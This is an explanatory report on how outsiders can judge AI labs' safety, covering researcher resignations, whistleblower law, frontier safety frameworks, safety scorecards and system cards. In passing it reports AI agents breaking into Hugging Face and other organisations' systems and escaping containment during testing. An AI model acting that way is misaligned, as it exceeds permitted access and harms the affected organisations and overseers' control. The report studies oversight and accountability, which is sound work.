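Investigators and courts usually obtain a company's internal evidence after a disaster. A researcher who resigns and explains why can give outsiders some of it sooner.

Safety researchers at AI labs test models for dangerous abilities and look for ways to keep the models under control. There are few of these researchers and many publish under their own names, so journalists and other researchers notice when one leaves. Those who leave can usually find another job quickly, and they often say publicly why they left. A worker who quit BP's Texas City refinery because it frightened him would probably have attracted no attention outside the plant.

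Resignations also put pressure on a lab. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. A lab therefore has a reason to answer a critic who has just left, and outsiders can learn from the answer.

### The OpenAI resignations of 2024

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Later reports about OpenAI's 20% computing pledge supported the second complaint. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. Sutskever left the same week but said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. *Why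 did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) nevertheless links his exit to disputes over the priority of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, had left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as its models approached human ability.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who took over some of Leike's responsibilities, left for Anthropic that August. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, and that OpenAI's leaders had supported such work. By his own account, then, his departure was not another protest.

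Leike's complaint came 26 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An outsider who believed him had reason to expect trouble at OpenAI, but no way to know what kind or when. Outsiders also couldn't tell from his move to Anthropic which lab was safer, since Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems too.

### Two resignations at Anthropic and Google

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, where he had worked on defences against bioterrorism. In February 2026 he resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril" and that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, complained that the letter lacked specifics. Sharma named no decision in which Anthropic had given way to those pressures, so the company had little to confirm or deny.

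When Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in July, he objected to a deal between Google and the Pentagon because, he said, it had no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He had already persuaded more than 250 employees to support a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). Google responded that it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replied that those commitments weren't binding.

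Google could settle that argument by publishing the contract's wording. But the dispute was about who may use Google's models and for what, so it gave outsiders no evidence about whether the models were becoming harder to control.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Staff can also speak up without resigning. In July 2026, employees of several AI labs signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support ways of deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories argued that society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. Lichtenberg reports more than 1,100 signatories, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports more than 1,300.

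Leaders of the labs also signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab, according to Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους*. A junior researcher at Anthropic therefore took little risk by signing, and the letter is weak evidence that staff disagreed with their employers. It is better evidence that competition makes it hard to slow down, since some of the signatories decide how fast their companies move. But those signatories also had a motive to blame competition, because it lets their companies avoid explaining their own choices.

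The letter also made no claim about conditions at any particular lab, so an outsider could learn from it that many insiders were worried, but not which company gave them the most reason to worry.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He was not a safety researcher, but he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

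He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first". He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not call it fake.

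Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors (Mills 2026, *Scoop*), but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. Outsiders should therefore read his resignation as a well-informed forecast, not as testimony that Anthropic had already become less careful.

He gave up Anthropic shares to make it. Staff had to stay six months before any of their shares vested (became theirs to keep), and he left after four. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a rival, but he had criticised both companies. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, he pledged in November to donate his equity.

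*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press. But several of Anthropic's safety researchers publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

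Hubinger's statement may be more useful than the resignation that prompted it, because he runs the work he described and was still employed at Anthropic. But he described a problem that no lab had solved, and he didn't say that Anthropic's safety work had got worse or was short of resources.

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to public anger about data centres, and warns that a message can spread because people keep seeing it, whether or not it is true. Jefferson Public Radio mentions Coxon's resignation as part of the background to Governor Newsom's order on AI safety ten days later.

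### Critics with more specific complaints

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at the start of October. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and was no longer careful enough as it hurried from one launch to the next. He cited its failure to contain its models during testing, and said that AI labs should copy the layers of backup at nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company could later show that it had taken these steps.

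Shaya Zarkesh published his criticism of Anthropic on 26 November, a week after its shares began trading and about three months after he left. He joined in October 2024 and rose to lead a team that built internal research tools. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he writes that Anthropic first doubted whether it should make AI more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the most advanced models without speeding up progress, and later came to see pushing ahead as desirable. He believes that people who think their own company is the safest find it easy to justify compromises that keep it ahead.

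杨 (2026), in *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*, reports that the former researcher cited as examples a change to Anthropic's commitment to pause development under certain conditions and its decision to keep offering zero data retention after planning to stop. Under zero data retention, a lab does not store a customer's exchanges with the model, which makes misuse harder to investigate. Outsiders can check both examples against Anthropic's published policies, but they cannot check his explanation that competition was behind them.

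Zarkesh gave Anthropic credit for its alignment research, for letting in outside evaluators and for delaying a new model's training. This praise makes him more believable than someone who found nothing good to say. He also wrote that his views hardened during hundreds of conversations after he left, so part of his letter reflects what outsiders told him.

### What keeps staff quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox published them. Before then, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were satisfied or because they had signed.

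Ordinary confidentiality terms remain. They protect real secrets, but they also make it hard to give the details an outsider would need to check a complaint. A researcher may feel free to say that a lab is rushing but not that it skipped a particular test on an unreleased model.

Unvested shares give researchers a reason to stay. Suppose a researcher will receive $2 million in shares over the next two years, in equal monthly amounts. Resigning today would forfeit all of it, while waiting a year would halve the loss. Somebody who becomes worried in January may therefore say nothing until December, when the information is almost a year old.

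Staff also have to think about their next job, since only a few companies train the most capable models. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after the Hugging Face investigation. They say colleagues are now "afraid of raising safety concerns", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three had argued internally against new designs that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and its investigators examined their phones.

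OpenAI denies that it fired the employees for speaking out. The employees deny sharing secrets and say they never received a written explanation. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters. Outsiders can't tell who is right without OpenAI's evidence, but the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking out either way.

Some people leave without making a public statement. Landymore writes that Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, told colleagues in an internal message before he left that the company was turning his team into a propaganda arm. The public would not have seen the message unless somebody passed it on.

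### Whistleblower protection under SB 53

SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting danger. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

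California's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices that a test environment is leaking may not qualify, because risk management may not be part of her job. Coxon trained models and Zarkesh ran research tools, so the protection probably would not have covered either of them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened the safeguards.

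California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities, but much of what worries people at AI labs is legal. For example, a lab that releases a model after a hurried test may have violated only its own standards, and perhaps not even those.

SB 53 also doesn't protect a post on social media, an article in a magazine or a conversation with an outside researcher. The law may bring warnings to officials who can act on them, but the public will get only an anonymised yearly report from the attorney general, starting in 2027.

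### Other reasons to leave

Some turnover is normal, and a growing lab will lose more people even if nothing is wrong. Departures, like incidents, should therefore be measured as rates. Six departures from a team of 60 is a lower rate than three from a team of 20.

Rivals also pay large sums for experienced researchers. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* names three people who left Anthropic shortly before Sharma, one of them a safety researcher. All three seemed to be staying in or near the AI industry. A safety researcher who takes the same job elsewhere may be leaving a bad lab or accepting a better offer. Landymore adds that some dramatic resignations advertise the departing employee's next company.

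Others leave over strategy. Turner objected to military work, and Zarkesh objected to the race between labs. Someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence will eventually resign from any company trying to build it, however careful the company is.

Anthropic's stock market listing makes staff departures and silence harder to interpret. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. A lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period, covers the rest and ends in stages up to mid-May 2027 for most holders. Some researchers will then have enough money to stop working. Others may have been waiting to sell before they criticise the company, so few complaints before May 2027 would be poor evidence that staff are content.

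Outsiders could compare the departure rate on the safety team with the rate in the rest of the company. If 10% of Anthropic's safety researchers and 10% of its other staff leave in the summer of 2027, money is probably the main explanation. If a quarter of the safety researchers leave while the rate for other staff is still 10%, outsiders should look for another explanation.

### Keeping a record of departures

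No lab appears to publish regular figures on how many safety researchers it employs and loses, and no one else has published a complete count. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its new employees for two years and OpenAI 67%, but those figures cover all kinds of staff. The closest thing to a count for a safety team came from Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. A drop of nearly half is too large to dismiss as ordinary turnover, but the figures were one person's estimate, and OpenAI may have classified its staff differently.

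A journalist or researcher could build a better record from public profiles, papers and announcements. For each lab, it would list who was on the safety team at the start of the year and who left during the year. Transfers to other teams should go in a separate column, since a lab can shrink its safety work without anyone resigning. The record should also give each person's reason for leaving in their own words, or "none given", and where they went next.

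A record of departures should also show whether the lab refilled the role, how long that took and whether the new person had the same authority. After Leike left, OpenAI disbanded his team, and Schulman, who took over alignment research, left about three months later. Both facts were public, and they were better evidence of the state of the work than the number of views Leike's post received.

The last column would hold the most specific claim that each person made:

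| Person | Most specific claim | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | His team struggled to get computing power | Only through leaks; OpenAI published no usage figures |
| Sharma | Staff face pressure to set aside their values | No; he named no decision |
| Turner | Google's Pentagon deal has no binding limits | Only if the contract becomes public |
| Coxon | Competition will force labs to cut corners | Not yet; it is a forecast |
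| Robinson | OpenAI failed to contain its models in testing | Yes; OpenAI confirmed it |
| Zarkesh | Anthropic changed its commitment to pause | Yes; by comparing its published policies |

Coxon had the largest audience but gave outsiders less to check than Robinson or Zarkesh did. Outsiders could check Robinson's claim because the failure was already public, so the claim added little new information. Claims that are both specific and previously unknown would be the most valuable, but confidentiality terms are also most likely to prevent them.

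### How much one resignation should change an estimate

An outsider can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far a public resignation should change their belief about a lab's safety. Suppose, using invented figures, that the outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that safety at the lab is getting worse, and that the chance of somebody resigning publicly over safety within a year is 60% if it is getting worse and 40% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 60% ÷ 40% = 1.5.

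The theorem is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

starting odds = 20% ÷ 80% = 0.25

new odds = 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375

new probability = 0.375 ÷ 1.375 ≈ 27%

A public resignation should therefore raise the estimate from 20% to about 27%, which justifies asking questions but not concluding that the lab has become unsafe. If the departing employee makes a specific claim that documents later confirm, the likelihood ratio might be 4, which would raise the estimate to 50%.

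A year without a public resignation is also evidence. Its ratio is 40% ÷ 60%, or about 0.67, which lowers the estimate from 20% to 14%. Now suppose that strict exit terms silence nine out of ten of those who would have spoken. The chances of a public resignation drop to 6% and 4%. A public resignation still has a ratio of 1.5, but a year without one lowers the estimate only from 20% to 19.7%. Under exit terms like OpenAI's old ones, the absence of public resignations can therefore provide almost no reassurance.

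Several resignations are harder to weigh than one. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each of five resignations would raise the estimate from 20% to about 65%, but that is correct only if each person gives independent evidence. Coxon said that METR's report on the Hugging Face breach had shaken him shortly before he resigned. If five people leave because they read the same report, an outsider who has also read it should count it only once.

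## Published safety frameworks

Outsiders could check Shaya Zarkesh's complaint about Anthropic's commitment to pause because the company keeps old versions of its safety framework online. A lab decides for itself which dangerous capabilities its framework covers and what it will do when it finds them, so a single version mainly shows what the lab is willing to promise. Outsiders can learn more by comparing it with the previous version.

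### The parts of a framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has the six parts that a reader should look for in any framework. Its rules on weapons worked like this:

| Part | What Anthropic wrote in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
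| Test | Anthropic must show that the model is well short of the threshold, using a version without its safety training |
| Required safeguard | "ASL-3" protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights |
| Decision-maker | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Exceptions | Faster or simpler interim measures, if they give the same level of assurance |
| Amendment | The officer proposes changes to the board |

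ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and a higher number means stricter safeguards. Anthropic had to run a full set of tests when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold since the last full tests, or when six months of other improvements had built up. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was safely below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

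A lab can weaken a framework by changing any of these parts. If it raises the threshold, tests less often or widens the exceptions but leaves the safeguards alone, a reader who checks only the list of safeguards will miss the change.

### What SB 53 makes labs publish

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the lab's thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The lab must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

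The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", so a lab might raise a threshold and call it a clarification. The deadline for explaining a change also runs from the date of the change, so a lab could amend its framework on 1 March, release a model under the looser rules on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March.

SB 53 sets no minimum for the framework's contents. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the law as having "no rigid testing regime". A lab therefore breaks the law if it ignores its own threshold, but not if it raises the threshold and publishes a reason. A lab also may not make materially false statements about following its framework, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

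Outsiders may also have to follow two documents for each lab. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the Californian and European rules, but kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. If a promise appears only in the voluntary document, a lab may be able to argue that SB 53 doesn't require it to justify dropping the promise.

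### Anthropic before and after version 3.0

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security before that security was ready, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". For a model it had already released, it would try interim measures first and withdraw the model if they failed. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, says that under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic would also pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

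Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures it wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
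- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that case. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose three labs are equally advanced, but only two have strong safeguards. The first promise wouldn't apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second wouldn't apply because one lab lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic would then have no duty to delay in the kind of close race that worries people most.

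Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". It added in the policy that if one careful lab paused, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it acknowledged this situation had not yet arisen.

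In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite. He wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replying on the forum LessWrong called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive", and argued that Anthropic could have stated the condition from the start. The old promise did read as unconditional, as the critic says, but Karnofsky is right that Anthropic could always revise it, so outsiders should read the amendment procedure first.

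In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish more. Every three to six months it will issue a Risk Report, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify it. If that argument depends heavily on rivals' models being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself on them, but it says these are not hard commitments. Outsiders have more to read than under version 2.2 but fewer firm commitments to hold the company to.

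Anthropic can still choose to wait, as it did when it delayed a new model's training to improve security. In April it clarified that it might pause in other situations too. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases.

### Small changes to a definition

Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) lists a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for each of the first three revisions. It lists none for version 3.0, the largest change, presumably because so little of the old text remained. Readers had to compare the old and new versions themselves to find what had been removed.

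The later changes look technical, but one of them concerns when the promises apply. In version 3.0, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic made clear that it meant progress in AI's overall abilities, not in researchers' productivity. Its example is a year in which labs use three times as much computing and their methods become three times as efficient:

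3 × 3 = 9 (a normal year)

9 × 9 = 81 (two years' progress in one)

In July, Anthropic considered a case in which AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose that progress would have fallen to threefold a year without the tools, but stays at ninefold with them. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, since two years at threefold also give ninefold. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, reasoning that a steady pace does not indicate runaway acceleration.

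That reason is sensible, but the same definition determines when Anthropic must consider delaying a model and when it must let outside experts review a heavily redacted Risk Report. A narrower definition can postpone both. Another change could lead to more outside reviews. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request one itself.

### OpenAI before and after version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models acting autonomously. OpenAI rated each as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if no rating was critical.

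In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its earlier framework with version 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version as focusing more sharply on the risks that matter most and strengthening the requirements for safeguards.

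OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracks, a change that Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) put in its headline. Under the old framework, a model counted as critical if it could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their own interests. OpenAI now wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A slow campaign of manipulation might well fail the last criterion. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave and its limits on political campaigning. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive", since the need for a wider response by society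 doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking the risk.

OpenAI also wrote that it may "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) described this as a sign of growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the level of risk in the world had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

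On paper, this is a firmer promise than Anthropic's. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless a rival does something specific and public, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals' progress or safety. But OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises version 2 for its more sensible structure and for covering the danger of misaligned models inside the company, but says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

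### Why a lab might weaken a promise

A lab may weaken a promise because keeping it would cost money or let a rival get ahead. It may also have learned that a danger is smaller than it thought, or found that its first draft didn't work. In 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. An unworkable draft is the more likely explanation, though an outsider could accuse Anthropic of relaxing a rule because it had broken it. Anthropic reported the lapse itself and said that hurried tests were worse, and a three-day overrun is a small reason to rewrite a policy.

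Three facts help tell these explanations apart: whether the change came just before a release, whether a model had come close to the threshold, and whether the lab replaced the safeguard it dropped.

| Change | Timing | Was a model near the threshold? | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops requiring ASL-3 security to protect against more kinds of insider, May 2025 | Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 | Yes; it applied ASL-3 to that model | None for those insiders |
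| Anthropic drops the unconditional pause, February 2026 | Weeks after it released Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, for one threshold on AI research | Risk Reports, a roadmap and two conditional promises |
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | One day before it released o3 | Earlier models had reached medium, the highest rating that still allowed release | Rules outside the framework |
| OpenAI adds the clause on rivals, April 2025 | One day before it released o3 | Not relevant; the clause covers all thresholds | Conditions on using it |

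The insider change got little attention, although the timing looks bad. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now also excluded, for example, any employee with standing access to the systems that run its models. Anthropic said the weapons threat came from large numbers of people tricking a model, not from a few employees stealing one. That may be true, but Anthropic could have said so in 2024, and outsiders should be more sceptical of this reason because it came a week before the lab needed it.

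The February 2026 change is harder to judge. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause, because it required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. The next threshold required at least ASL-4, which was meant to stop theft by governments. Anthropic had not worked out the details of ASL-4, so it changed the promise before it became difficult to keep.

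Anthropic presents this as candour, and announcing a retreat early is better than quietly breaking a promise. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic's own explanation relies on what competitors might do, so competition was at least part of the reason for the change, whatever Anthropic had also learned about testing.

The same checks will be useful when OpenAI next revises its framework. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. If OpenAI later redefines that level, outsiders should ask whether Astra would have met the old definition.

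### The AI Safety Index

Few people have time to compare versions of several frameworks, so many rely on scorecards. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. A panel of outside experts grades companies on 37 indicators in six areas, partly using the companies' survey answers. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the survey for the first time in the index's previous edition.

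The July 2026 edition graded nine companies:

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F | D |
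| xAI | D | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F | D- |

The existential safety grade covers whether a company is prepared to control AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Every company did better on sharing information than on existential safety, and for the top three, these were their highest and lowest grades.

This may partly reflect the companies themselves, since publishing a policy is easier than solving the problem it describes. But the index also rewards publication, because the panel can read a framework and can't watch staff apply it. Information sharing alone accounts for 10 of the 37 indicators. A lab could therefore raise its grade by publishing a better document without changing its practices. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs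 in use.

The Hugging Face breach illustrates this. The index gave OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment, the highest grade any company received, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind also got. Press coverage of the index appeared on 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents began the main attack. OpenAI's staff had already seen early signs of trouble, but the public didn't learn of them until August.

An overall grade can also hide an important change. Anthropic got a C+ both before and after it dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. But the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). That comment was a better warning sign than any of the grades because it described what had changed and showed that four competitors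 had moved in the same direction.

Other scorecards are narrower. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores only what developers disclose, so it does not measure safety. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies manage risk, but its ratings also depend largely on what the companies publish.

### Company promises and regulators' standards

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the limit on unplanned shutdowns, so PG&E can't raise it when Diablo Canyon has a bad year or another utility's reactor is worse. An AI lab in the same position could change its own threshold, and under SB 53 it would only have to publish a reason.

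Regulators do relax their standards, but usually in public, and the company doesn't make the decision. A 2020 law required modern cockpit alerts on new aircraft certified after December 2022. Boeing couldn't get two versions of the 737 MAX certified in time, so it had to ask Congress for an exemption. Families of the crash victims objected, and Congress granted the exemption only on the condition that other safety improvements were made. Boeing got most of what it wanted, but outsiders knew about the request while they could still oppose it.

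A regulator's standard also applies to competitors. Anthropic defends version 3.0 largely by arguing that one lab can't safely stop while others carry on, and OpenAI's clause on rivals reflects a similar worry. Neither company would need such a clause if the same threshold and safeguards were compulsory for all labs. Anthropic itself writes that the best solution would be for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety case is good enough.

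One advantage of company frameworks is that labs can update them as fast as their models change. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. A lab can hardly violate a vague framework, but a detailed one soon goes out of date, as Anthropic found with its three-month deadline. California could preserve labs' flexibility to update their frameworks and still help outsiders by requiring labs to publish a marked-up copy of every change, with the reason, 30 days before it takes effect.

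## Model documentation and tests by outsiders

Outsiders can read a lab's safety framework to learn which dangers it intends to test for, but the results are elsewhere, mostly in the system card. A lab publishes this document with a model to describe the model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards.

California's SB 53 now requires developers to publish some of this information by the time they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't list the tests they must run, so cards vary widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's cards.

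### From the first test to the published card

Training produces a series of versions of a model, called snapshots. The lab chooses which snapshot to test, which tests to run, and how much time and how many attempts to allow. Employees or other AI models grade the answers. Employees then write and review a draft, and outsiders usually see only the final text.

Anthropic explained some of its choices in the Opus 5 card:

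| Step | What Anthropic did | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | Left out biology tests that need human participants | What those tests would have found |
| Choosing a version | Ran its tests of AI research on an earlier snapshot that it judged representative | How far the final model differed |
| Setting limits | Raised the time limit on one hacking test from 5 hours to 12 | The scores under other limits |
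| Grading | Let Opus 5 judge whether its own break-ins had used the intended flaw | How often it judged wrongly |
| Reviewing the draft | Had another model compare one section with internal records | The draft and the records |

The limits can change the result. On the hacking test with the 12-hour limit, Opus 5 averaged 9.62 points out of 16. When the testers' software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early, the average rose to 10.14. A low score may therefore mean that a model is weak or that the lab didn't try hard to get its best performance. Outsiders also can't tell from a list of scores how many days the testing teams had, or whether they asked for more.

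To review the section on alignment, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model a near-final draft and access to many internal discussion channels. Mythos 5 found no misrepresentation in the claims it checked, but it reported that the draft didn't cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents and understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft and published the review. The published review was useful because readers rarely learn what a draft left out, but Anthropic chose the reviewer and wrote its instructions.

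Labs also edit cards after publishing them. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lists corrections to several scores and a reworded promise, in which "all future models" above a certain capability became "all future frontier models". Anthropic said this restored the promise's original wording from the Opus 4.5 card. Outsiders can check that against the earlier card, but someone who hadn't saved the first version of the Opus 4.6 card would depend on the changelog to know that anything had changed.

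### Four warning signs in a card

A late model card is the easiest warning sign to spot. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short card about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental. SB 53 would now prohibit such a delay for most new frontier models, but it exempts models shared mainly so that others can develop or evaluate them. A lab might try to use that exemption for another "experimental" release.

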